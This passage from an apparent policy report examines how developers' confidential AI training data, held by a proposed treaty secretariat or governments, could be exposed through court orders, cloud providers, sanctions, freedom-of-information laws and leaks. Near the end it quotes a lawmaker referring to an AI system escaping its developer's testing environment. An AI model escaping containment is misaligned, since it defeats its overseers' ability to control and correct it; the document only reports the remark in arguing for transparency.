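| Technical file on the secretariat's servers | Yes, as a document the organisation holds |
| Checkpoint on the same servers | Very probably; certainly if the agreement covers data and software |
| Declaration sent to member states | The secretariat's copy, yes; the members' copies, probably not |
| Notes an inspector takes at the developer's data centre | Yes, in any country bound by the agreement |
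| Code that inspectors read but leave with the developer | No, because the organisation never holds it |

The last row shows a drawback of on-site review. Code that stays with the developer is still subject to ordinary court orders, as it was before the treaty.

If the publisher in the copyright case asked a judge in the host state for the technical file, the secretariat would normally alert the foreign ministry, which would inform the court. The judge should then refuse to order disclosure, as the Supreme Court of Canada did, without asking how important the file was to the case. An inspector carrying notes on a laptop would have less protection on a stopover in a country outside the agreement, where customs officers might copy the disk. The secretariat could avoid this by forbidding staff to take files through such countries.

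Protection depends largely on whether the secretariat objects to demands for data. A small organisation that relied on its host for money and security might hand over a file to avoid a quarrel. The treaty should therefore require the secretariat to claim inviolability whenever anyone demands a developer's data, and to tell the developer about the demand immediately. The treaty should also name a tribunal that can rule within days if a national court misapplies the law. The 1946 Convention sends disputes between the UN and its members to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept as decisive, but an independent AI body could not request such an opinion without the UN's authorisation.

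## Court orders for copies held elsewhere

An organisation with inviolable archives can refuse a court order for its own files, but the developer, the US department that forwarded the submission and perhaps a cloud company also hold copies. Analysts and contractors also remember what they read. A publisher or prosecutor who cannot get a file from the secretariat will try these sources instead, and different rules apply to each.

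### The developer's own copy

Discovery allows each side in an American civil lawsuit to demand documents from the other before trial. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and producing them must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, and judges more often order their disclosure under conditions than refuse it.

A plaintiff would find it convenient to request a report that a developer had written for a treaty body, because it would collect in one place, in the developer's own words, what the plaintiff would otherwise have to piece together from code and engineers' testimony. American rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. If the developer submitted a report containing legal advice to a government, most federal appeals courts would treat the developer as having given up the confidentiality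 of that advice towards everyone else.

The plaintiff would also know exactly what to ask for. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how people who sue over AI systems must show why they need internal information, but often cannot do so without already having some of it. A treaty that required a report on every large training run would remove this obstacle, because everyone would know that the report existed and roughly what it contained.

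Judges might also be more willing to order disclosure of a report than of code. Cen and colleagues reviewed 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, a California appeals court reasoned partly that published articles and patents already explained the program's method. A developer could use the same argument to offer its report instead of its code. This would work only if the report, unlike the technical file in the earlier example, described the code without including it.

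The copyright suits against OpenAI show how courts limit the harm when they do allow access. In September 2024, authors suing the company in California agreed with it on rules for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data on a secured computer without an internet connection. They could not bring phones or cameras into the room, and could take notes but not copy the data into them. In the New York Times's separate suit, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search the data on virtual machines it controlled. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers complained that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested.

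Arrangements like these usually operate under a protective order, in which the judge decides who may see each class of document and for what purpose. The strictest class is normally open only to outside lawyers and approved experts, not to a competitor's employees. The judge can punish violations as contempt of court. This protects a developer better than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, because a rival government's inspector who read the same code would face no comparable penalty.

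But a protective order also makes judges more willing to order disclosure. In the New York litigation, OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over 20 million of its users' ChatGPT conversations. The court ordered OpenAI to produce them anyway, and in January 2026 a senior judge upheld the order, partly because of the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order.

A judge can also lift a protective order later. In 2016 a federal court ordered disclosure of the code for FST, another DNA program, which New York City's crime laboratory had developed. The following year the judge lifted the restrictions at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. An audit had found a design choice in FST that did not appear in its documentation. According to Cen and colleagues, a defendant in New Jersey then used that finding to win access to TrueAllele's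 code. A private developer would have a stronger claim to secrecy than a city laboratory, but one company's disclosed code could still help a plaintiff demand a competitor's.

Foreign litigants can also seek evidence in the United States, where a federal statute lets a court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a case in another country. The judge may refuse the request or grant it with a protective order.

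### The government's copy

The US department's copy is fairly safe from private litigants, as long as the department wants to protect it. Many federal departments forbid their staff to produce documents or testify without a senior official's approval, and the Supreme Court accepted this practice in *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* in 1951. State courts generally cannot enforce a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, against a federal official who refuses on these grounds, but a federal judge can review the refusal. A department with no interest in the dispute might also decide that releasing the file is less trouble than defending it.

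The developer has much less protection from the government itself. Prosecutors can ask the department for its copy, and a grand jury can demand the developer's. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer could not refuse to file a report on the grounds that it might reveal a crime. The US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies' confidential information but lets officials share it with other federal agencies to enforce any law. If Congress copied that exception for AI, a report on a training run could lead to a tax or competition investigation.

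A treaty clause that allows the data to be used only for checking compliance would not necessarily prevent this. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation does not automatically bind American courts as domestic law. Unless the treaty clearly made the limit binding on those courts, Congress would have to pass a statute to make it enforceable.

Sharing information voluntarily creates the same exposure. In the case Kaiser recounts, Canadian police used the World Bank's copies to obtain wiretaps. An AI secretariat that sent a file to a national prosecutor could not control what that country's courts later did with the copy. The same applies to declarations it sends to other member states.

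### Data stored with a cloud company

American courts can order companies to produce data they control abroad. In 2013 a judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft challenged it, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant did not extend to data outside the United States. Congress reversed this result in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored.

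Investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored files, and to get one they must show a judge probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' stored content to private litigants. So the publisher in the copyright case would probably fail if it asked an American court to order the cloud company to produce the secretariat's copy. It would have to demand the file from the developer instead, or try a court in another country where the cloud company operates.

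An international organisation has a further defence if the President has designated it under the International Organizations Immunities Act. The Act protects an organisation's property and assets from search "wherever located and by whomsoever held", which should cover files on a cloud company's servers. But someone has to raise the immunity, and the secretariat might not learn of the demand in time, because a judge can forbid the provider to tell its customer about a warrant. A provider that did not recognise the customer's legal status might comply without objecting.

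Contracts cannot override a valid order, though a provider can promise to challenge demands, notify the customer when the law allows it, and store data in a particular country. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

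An agreement with the host state binds only that state, not the United States. The host could pass a law forbidding the provider to surrender the organisation's data, but American courts can order production despite such a law, after weighing both countries' interests. The provider would then have to choose which country's law to obey. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special procedure for raising this conflict, but only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. A treaty body planning to use an American provider would therefore have a reason to prefer a host state with such an agreement.

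Encryption offers more certain protection. If the secretariat alone holds the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable data. This works for storing a technical file or a checkpoint. To test the model or re-run part of its training, however, the secretariat must decrypt the data on the machines it uses. To keep the data protected, it would have to use its own machines or ones whose operator could not read their memory.

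### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

A government can also put pressure on an organisation's suppliers without seeking any data. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which prosecutes war crimes and genocide, has 125 member states, not including the United States. After the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail, according to an Associated Press report that JusticeInfo summarised. After the sanctions, the court was "virtually paralyzed in its work", according to heise online's *Criminal Court*.

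Microsoft gave a different account, telling Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, since an institution can keep its service while one user loses his account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that neither the court nor Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would explain who had switched off the account. It added that Microsoft's lawyers had since concluded that customers must decide which of their employees get access. This would keep Microsoft out of a similar dispute, but leave the customer to decide whether to cut off its own official.

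The court depended on technology for much more than email. According to JusticeInfo, the prosecutor's office launched Project Harmony, an evidence management platform partly funded by the European Union, in 2022. In 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from Germany, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft by September 2026. The court had also paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted its payroll.

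Moving to European suppliers did not remove the risk. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court that same month, and attributes such withdrawals to fear of American sanctions. A supplier with American customers or banks has much to lose from sanctions wherever it is based.

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. In *Settlement Agreement* (2026), a notice that also covers unrelated matters, the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) announced the listing and four licences for continued dealings with the court. One licence covers telecommunications and business software. It lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software and has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed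 by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

That licence reduces the immediate danger, but the US government can withdraw it. Penalties for companies and individuals that serve the court are due to take effect on 7 April 2027, according to *ICC discusses planned US sanctions*, a Reuters report of 30 November in The Jerusalem Post. The court's members were meeting that week to discuss how to delay or soften the penalties. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate the EU's Blocking Statute before "the licence" expires. He probably meant one of the other three licences, if the software licence has no end date. The statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, so activating it would give suppliers a legal reason to keep serving the court, but could also leave them facing penalties in both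 the US and the EU.

A treaty body could lose control of data it has promised to protect, though these accounts contain no allegation that American officials read the court's files. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), all of the court's property in American hands is now blocked, and its holders must report it to the Treasury. If an AI secretariat's property were blocked in the same way, an American cloud company might refuse to let it retrieve or delete a developer's checkpoint. Lawyers could dispute whether stored data counts as blocked property, but the checkpoint would stay on the company's servers in the meantime.

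### What staff and contractors know

A court that cannot obtain a document may be able to question someone who has read it, unless that person has immunity. The 1946 Convention that protects the UN's archives also gives UN officials immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. The American immunities statute gives similar immunity to employees of the organisations it covers. An analyst could therefore refuse to testify about a developer's code she had reviewed at work. The protection continues after she leaves, because it depends on what she was doing when she learned the information.

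The immunity belongs to the organisation, which can waive it. Under the 1946 Convention, the UN Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity where the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Convention does not mention the interests of a company whose secrets the official knows. A secretariat with the same rule might let an analyst testify in a fraud trial even if her evidence would reveal a developer's training method.

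Contractors such as cloud engineers and outside security testers are more exposed than officials, because an ordinary service contract cannot give them immunity from a subpoena. The 1946 Convention also protects "experts on missions" for the UN, who need not be UN staff. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that Malaysian courts had to respect the immunity of a UN human rights expert whom companies had sued over a magazine interview. An AI agreement could give outside evaluators the same status, though governments would probably resist extending it to every technician with access to a server.

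Immunity stops a court from compelling an analyst on loan from a government to testify, but it does not stop that government from asking her, once she returns to her old job, what she learned. Only her duty of secrecy then protects the information, and her future career may depend on the people asking. The developer's own engineers, who know more than anyone at the secretariat, have no immunity.

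### Clauses that would narrow each exposure

American census law offers a model for protecting the developer's copy. In 1961, in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census reports, although the law protected the copies at the Census Bureau. Congress changed the law the next year, so the copies a business keeps are now "immune from legal process", and nobody may use them as evidence without the business's consent. An AI agreement could require every member to enact the same rule for developers' and governments' copies of reports on training runs. The rule would need an exception for prosecuting a developer that lied in its report.

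The bar should cover the report but not the underlying facts. Otherwise a developer could hide evidence of copyright infringement by including it in a submission. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), about a statute protecting accident data that local governments collect to qualify for road safety funding. The statute protected an accident report held by an office that had collected it for that purpose, but not the same report held by the police, who had written it for their own purposes. Under this approach, the publisher could still inspect the training data under a protective order but could not demand the summary that the developer wrote for inspectors.

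The agreement could require the secretariat to keep technical files and checkpoints on its own servers rather than a cloud company's, hold the only encryption keys, and use software that its staff can maintain if a supplier leaves. A new body could adopt this arrangement from the start, whereas the ICC had to replace its software while its work continued. However, a small secretariat might defend its servers less well than a large cloud company would, and foreign intelligence services would certainly try to break in. The secretariat could limit that risk by leaving checkpoints at the developer's site and storing only what it could not examine there.

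A notice clause would help protect every copy of a developer's data. It would require any government, contractor or employee who received a demand for the data to tell both the secretariat and the developer, and to object to producing anything for at least 14 days. This would give the developer time to ask a judge to block or narrow the demand. If a criminal court had ordered secrecy, the holder could instead notify an independent panel, which would check whether the organisation's immunity applied. American providers could follow this procedure only if Congress wrote it into law, because a treaty clause alone might not override a judge's secrecy order.

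The agreement should also bar the secretariat from waiving an employee's immunity from testifying about a developer's secrets unless the developer consents. There is a precedent in the ICC's rules, which treat information the Red Cross obtained through its work as privileged and protect current and former Red Cross employees from having to testify about it.

Members could also promise not to sanction the organisation or its suppliers. That promise would not bind a state that never joined, as the ICC's experience shows, and a member could withdraw before imposing sanctions. The treaty should therefore keep the promise in force for a fixed period after withdrawal, long enough for the secretariat to move its systems and return or delete the data it holds.

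## Freedom-of-information requests for submitted data

Anyone entitled to make a freedom-of-information request can ask for a developer's file in a short letter, usually without giving a reason, whereas a litigant needs a lawsuit to demand it. Freedom-of-information laws bind governments and, in the European Union, the EU's own institutions, but not normally private companies or treaty organisations. Someone who wants a developer's submission to a treaty organisation will therefore ask a member state for its copy.

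The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets almost anyone, including foreign citizens and competitors, request records from a federal agency. At some agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, businesses file most of the requests. The Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to the raw data of a diabetes study because the researchers, a private group with government funding, had never given it to the agency. If inspectors read training code at the developer's site and leave it there, requesters can obtain only the inspectors' notes.

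### One request in Washington

Suppose a journalist asks the US department for everything it holds on the run of 10^26 operations. The department has 20 working days to answer, or 30 in unusual circumstances, though many requests take far longer. If it thinks it may have to release confidential commercial information, a 1987 executive order normally requires it to tell the developer and allow time for objections. Officials then go through the declaration and the technical file piece by piece, because they must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

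If the department refuses, the journalist can appeal within the department and then sue in a federal court. The judge decides the question afresh, may read the file in private, and makes the department justify each refusal. Departments normally give the court a list of what they have withheld and why. Even this list can reveal something useful, such as that one developer submitted four technical files in a year.

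If the department decides to release the file, the developer can sue to stop it by arguing that the decision is unlawful or unreasonable. Its case is weaker because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA's exemptions allow a department to withhold information but do not require it to. The developer will usually rely on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets and similar business information unless another law authorises the disclosure. The judge normally considers only the record the department compiled, so the developer must make its full case when it first objects.

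### Exemption 4 after the food stamp case

Exemption 4 of FOIA covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that a department obtained from someone else. For 45 years, courts often required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Then the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the food stamp programme. A court ordered the department to release the figures, and the department chose not to appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a retailers' trade association, took over the case.

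In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled for the retailers and rejected the competitive harm test. Six justices held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The other three justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

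A technical file should pass this test easily, and a confidentiality clause in an AI agreement would supply the assurance. But Congress had already added another condition in 2016. A department may withhold information under Exemption 4 only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about clinical data for a muscular dystrophy drug, a federal appeals court in New York held that the protected interests are the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The department could probably show such harm for recent training code, but it would struggle to show it for the start date of a training run that ended two years ago.

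Exemption 4 also fits the department's own work poorly. If an analyst estimated how efficiently the developer used its chips, the department would have produced that estimate rather than obtained it from the developer. A judge might protect the estimate because it revealed the developer's figures, but the developer would have to rely on that argument. The developer also may not be able to rely on the government to defend the file, since the retailers in the food stamp case had to do so themselves.

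### The statute for chemical declarations

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* gives chemical companies firmer protection and lets them seek compensation from the US government for lost secrets. It bars release under FOIA of confidential business information that the government acquires under the Act or the Convention (22 U.S.C. § 6744). FOIA recognises such bars in Exemption 3, so the department has to show only that the information falls within the bar. The 2016 condition about foreseeable harm does not apply.

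The definition of protected information in the U.S. Code includes the category in Exemption 4 and adds specific items, such as a plant's design process, technology or operating method. A statute for AI could similarly list training code, model weights, the mixture of training data and the number of chips. It would also have to cite Exemption 3 expressly, as Congress has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009.

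The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the chemical declarations. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* lists which boxes on its forms contain protected information, so companies need not mark them. To protect anything else in a declaration, a company must identify it in a cover letter and describe how disclosure would probably cause competitive harm. If the government uses inspection papers to write its own documents, it must mark and handle those documents as confidential too. Applied to AI, that rule would help protect the analyst's estimate.

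Under BIS's rules, the statute's protection does not extend to advance notices of imports and exports of the most tightly controlled chemicals, so companies have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions and, for exports, on export control law. An AI agreement would depend heavily on advance notices of training runs, so Congress would need to protect those notices explicitly.

Under one of Section 6744's four exceptions, the government must give the information to the OPCW and other member states as the Convention requires, so the bar on public release does not limit onward sharing.

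It must also give the information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior member of the minority party asks in writing. Members and staff may not disclose the information unless the law requires or authorises them to. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say during legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in the public record. The Supreme Court accepted that he could not be questioned about it. A member who read out a developer's training method would probably have the same protection.

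Another exception allows the law enforcement sharing with other federal agencies described earlier. It also allows disclosure in legal proceedings if confidentiality is preserved as far as practicable. Under BIS's rules, hearings in its enforcement cases are closed unless the judge finds good cause to open them.

The broadest exception requires the government to disclose information if it determines that disclosure is in the national interest, a term the statute does not define. The State Department decides case by case, in coordination with other agencies. The department must normally give the company 30 days' notice. If the company objects, the department must also provide a hearing and an answer at least ten days before the planned release. It can skip the notice if giving it would be contrary to national security or law enforcement needs.

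This exception could leave an AI developer worse off in court than Exemption 4 would. The Trade Secrets Act permits disclosures that another law authorises, and a finding of national interest would supply that authorisation. After a serious AI accident, an administration might reasonably decide that the public should see the developer's file. Congress could narrow the exception so that the government could publish safety findings and test results in such a case, but never code or model weights.

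### Copies in Britain and other member states

If the agreement sent declarations to every member state, a requester could file in the country with the most open disclosure law. According to BIS, the US government marks all facility information in its chemical declarations "protected", the middle of the OPCW's three confidentiality classes. Such a marking does not always determine whether another country releases the information. In Sweden, a secrecy stamp is only a warning, and officials make a new decision each time someone requests the document. Swedish law does protect information received under some international agreements if its release would impair the country's ability to take part in them.

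Several exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 could apply to the same file. Under most of them, officials must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it.

| British exemption | What it would protect | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| Section 27(2) | Confidential information from another state or an international organisation | Yes |
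| Section 41 | Information from someone else, if release would be a breach of confidence for which a person could sue | No separate test, but the public interest can defeat the claim of confidence |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |
| Section 44 | Information that another law forbids the authority to release | No |

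If the journalist asks a British department for the American developer's declaration, which the department received from the secretariat, section 27(2) is the most suitable exemption. The department would have to show only that the secretariat supplied the declaration on confidential terms or could reasonably expect it to be kept confidential, not that release would do harm. It would still have to weigh the public interest, and the public interest in disclosing a declaration about a dangerous model might be strong.

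Section 41 starts from the opposite presumption, because a court normally enforces a duty of confidence unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs it. The developer would need to show that the duty still covered its information after two governments and a secretariat had passed it along. The agreement should therefore state that each recipient owes the duty to the developer as well.

A requester who disagrees with the department can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. If the department decides to release the file, the developer has no right of appeal under the Act and would have to ask a court to intervene, probably within days.

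Section 44 offers the most dependable protection, but only if Parliament passes a secrecy law for the treaty. Parliament did this for chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which generally forbids disclosure of information about a particular business that the government obtained under the Act or the Convention. The ban lasts as long as the business continues, unless the business consents to disclosure or another exception applies. An AI agreement could require every member to enact a similar ban before the secretariat sends that member any declarations.

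### The EU and drug trial data

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents access to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, including documents that outsiders supplied. EU agencies follow the same rules. The regulation still applies to documents that Article 78 of the AI Act covers. A requester who wanted a developer's documentation from the AI Office would ordinarily get an answer within 15 working days. If refused, the requester could ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the General Court.

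The Regulation protects commercial interests (including intellectual property), inspections and investigations unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. That exception does not apply to documents whose release would undermine public security or international relations, so the Commission would probably rely on those grounds to withhold a treaty submission.

The most useful precedents for developers involve medicines. PTC Therapeutics submitted to the European Medicines Agency a report on a clinical trial of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another drug company asked for the report, the agency decided to release it after removing some details, such as batch numbers and the method PTC used to measure the drug's concentration. PTC sued, arguing that the entire report was confidential.

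The General Court's president suspended the release while the case continued, but PTC lost in 2018 and again before the Court of Justice in January 2020. On the same day, the Court of Justice also ruled against MSD Animal Health, which wanted to stop the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. It held that an agency may sometimes presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but does not have to. Companies therefore had to explain how releasing specific passages would harm them, and the risk had to be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

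In light of PTC's defeat, an AI developer should justify secrecy passage by passage when it submits a file. It could make a stronger case than PTC did. A trial report describes how patients responded to a drug, whereas a technical file may contain the instructions for producing the model. Drug companies also have patents, and EU law stops competitors for years from relying on their trial data to get a copy approved. Once a training method becomes public, its developer has no comparable period of protection.

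The EU courts have been more protective of enforcement files. They let the Commission presume that documents in cartel and merger cases are confidential as a group, because disclosure could discourage companies from cooperating and let outsiders disrupt investigations. The Commission could claim the same presumption for a case against an AI developer. Routine documentation looks more like the drug reports, which received less protection.

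A developer's strongest protection may come from a rule on "sensitive" documents, which institutions may release only with the originator's consent. The rule covers documents from international organisations, but only if they carry one of the EU's higher security classifications and protect essential interests such as public security or defence. Ordinary trade secrets would not qualify on their own. A file on training a model with dangerous capabilities might, but the organisation would be the originator and could consent to release without asking the developer.

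EU rules on environmental information could also lead to disclosure, because authorities generally cannot withhold information about emissions into the environment to protect commercial interests. If a data centre ran on its own gas turbines, its emissions could reveal roughly how much electricity it used, and so how much computing it could have done. Lawyers could dispute how far the rule extends to power bought from the grid. Negotiators could reduce the risk by keeping emissions figures out of declarations about individual runs.

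### Reports under American AI laws and bills

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on what the public may see of frontier developers' reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require much less technical detail than an AI treaty probably would, but they are the closest domestic models for one.

California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, separates published documents from confidential reports. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and large developers must also publish their safety framework. They may remove trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

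The state's Office of Emergency Services receives other reports, which cover serious safety incidents and large developers' assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, along with certain reports from employees. The exemption applies to the whole report, so officials don't have to decide whether each sentence is a trade secret. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying developers or compromising their secrets.

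The office and the state's attorney general may also send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, but the law does not require them to ask the developer. A copy sent to a federal department would be subject to FOIA. California's exemption would not bind the department, which would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal protection.

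The governor signed the final revision of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two reporting channels that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run. The department may pass on incident reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For any record without a specific exemption, New York's general public records law protects trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected a similar competitive-injury test for federal records, so the same information could be exempt from disclosure under federal law but not under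 New York law.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would have required large developers to publish an independent audit with sensitive parts removed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Private verification organisations would have seen the full records of the largest developers. The bill would also have exempted the organisations' assessment reports and supporting materials from FOIA once a new Commerce Department official received them, according to PolicyRisk.

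By early December, Congress had three serious proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the first two rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Under the reasoning in *Forsham*, a private verifier's files would normally stay outside FOIA until the government obtained them, whereas a government evaluator's notes would be federal records from the start. The SAFE AI Act's approach therefore needs a dedicated exemption more than the other two do.

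None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer might therefore have to file with several governments and protect similar information under several public records laws. If the United States joined an AI agreement, Congress could prevent this for treaty data by applying one federal secrecy rule to every copy, including those in state offices.

### What organisations publish themselves

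An international organisation can adopt its own disclosure policy even though national laws do not bind it. Since 2010 the World Bank has made most of its documents available, subject to a list of exceptions. One exception covers information that a member country or company supplied in confidence, which the Bank does not release without the supplier's permission. Requesters can appeal a refusal to an internal committee and then, on some grounds, to a panel of outside experts. They usually cannot take the Bank to a national court, because the Bank's archives are inviolable.

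The OPCW, by contrast, makes secrecy the default. An AI secretariat could combine the two approaches by publishing its own decisions by default and banning the release of developers' files. The ban should be in the treaty itself, so that a later board under public pressure could not vote to publish information that developers had submitted under an older policy.

### The argument for public access

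Secrecy also protects governments and regulators from scrutiny. An agency that missed a dangerous training run, for example, would have a reason to withhold the file. Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, argue that democratic control of public decisions requires access to the documents that public agencies hold. They thought the draft EU AI Act unreasonably favoured secrecy, and proposed letting people request access under a scheme modelled on medicines regulation.

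American campaigners and some politicians have made similar demands. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what frontier models can do. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that summer, Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin called an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

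Medicine supplies good evidence for their view. Governments spent billions stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu, partly in the belief that it prevented serious complications. Independent researchers from the Cochrane network took years to obtain the full trial reports from European regulators and the manufacturer, Roche. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Outsiders found problems that mattered for public spending even though regulators had approved the drug.

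Firms reply that disclosure would let competitors copy their work and discourage investment in research, as Spina Alì and Yu acknowledge. For frontier AI, another objection does not depend on profit. An agreement to limit dangerous training would undermine its own purpose by publishing efficient training methods, because anyone could use them, including states outside the agreement. Neither objection justifies hiding whether a developer broke the rules. The Tamiflu researchers needed trial results, not the manufacturing process, and outside experts could likewise learn a lot from an AI model's safety tests without seeing its code.

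The agreement could specify which records the secretariat will publish before anyone requests them. The secretariat would publish the rules it applied, the tests it ran, any violation it confirmed, and a notice whenever it withheld evidence that affected its conclusions. Training code, checkpoints and the exact mixture of training data would stay confidential. Chip counts and dates would help outsiders check a government's claims, so the secretariat could publish them in broad ranges after a year or two. A suspected violation could justify earlier publication, but an independent panel should decide that, since both the developer and the governments involved might prefer to keep the data secret.

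## Investigating and punishing a leak

If an employee of an international organisation leaks a developer's file, national police cannot simply search the organisation's offices or question its staff, so the organisation has to investigate the leak itself. Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality sets out a detailed procedure for this. The OPCW followed it in 2019 and 2020, after someone leaked an internal paper about a chemical attack in Syria, but never established who had given the paper to the website that published it.

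### When the OPCW must investigate

The OPCW defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of its information to a person, a government or a private body, whatever the motive or result. It also forbids ignoring the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An analyst at an AI secretariat who copied a checkpoint to a private laptop would break the second rule even if nobody else saw the copy. That rule helps a developer because it might never be able to prove that a rival had received the checkpoint.

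The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning a reasonable belief based on specific facts. They must also investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach. A firm cannot compel an investigation by alleging one, so a developer that recognised its own training method in a competitor's model would have to persuade its government to complain, or send its evidence to the Director-General and hope that it was enough.

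The investigation begins with a preliminary review to determine whether there is a prima facie case, meaning an allegation with enough evidence that, if true, it could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there isn't, the Director-General may close the matter. If the investigation continues, investigators can collect documents, interview staff in confidence and ask a government how it has handled OPCW information. They may also consult a company's representatives, only if a member state nominates them.

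Once there is a prima facie case, the OPCW's Director-General can take interim measures against a suspected employee, such as blocking their access to files, stopping their pay or, in a serious case, suspending them. If a member state appears responsible, the Director-General can only propose action to the Executive Council, where that state may have a seat. The OPCW cannot order an outsider to stop using the leaked data. A developer would need such an order more urgently than any other remedy, and would have to get it from a national court.

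The Director-General writes the final report in two versions. The full version goes to those directly involved in the investigation, including any accused employee, and to a state that alleged the breach. Any member state may request the shorter version, which leaves out confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff. The rules do not mention sending either version to the company whose secret leaked. A developer would need to know exactly which files had leaked and when, for example to decide whether to sue a competitor. An AI agreement should therefore entitle the developer to the part of the full report that concerns its own data.

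If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should issue a progress report. Three months is quick for an international organisation, but a competitor could train a new model with a stolen method in that time.

### Penalties and the waiver of immunity

| Who is responsible | What the OPCW can do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
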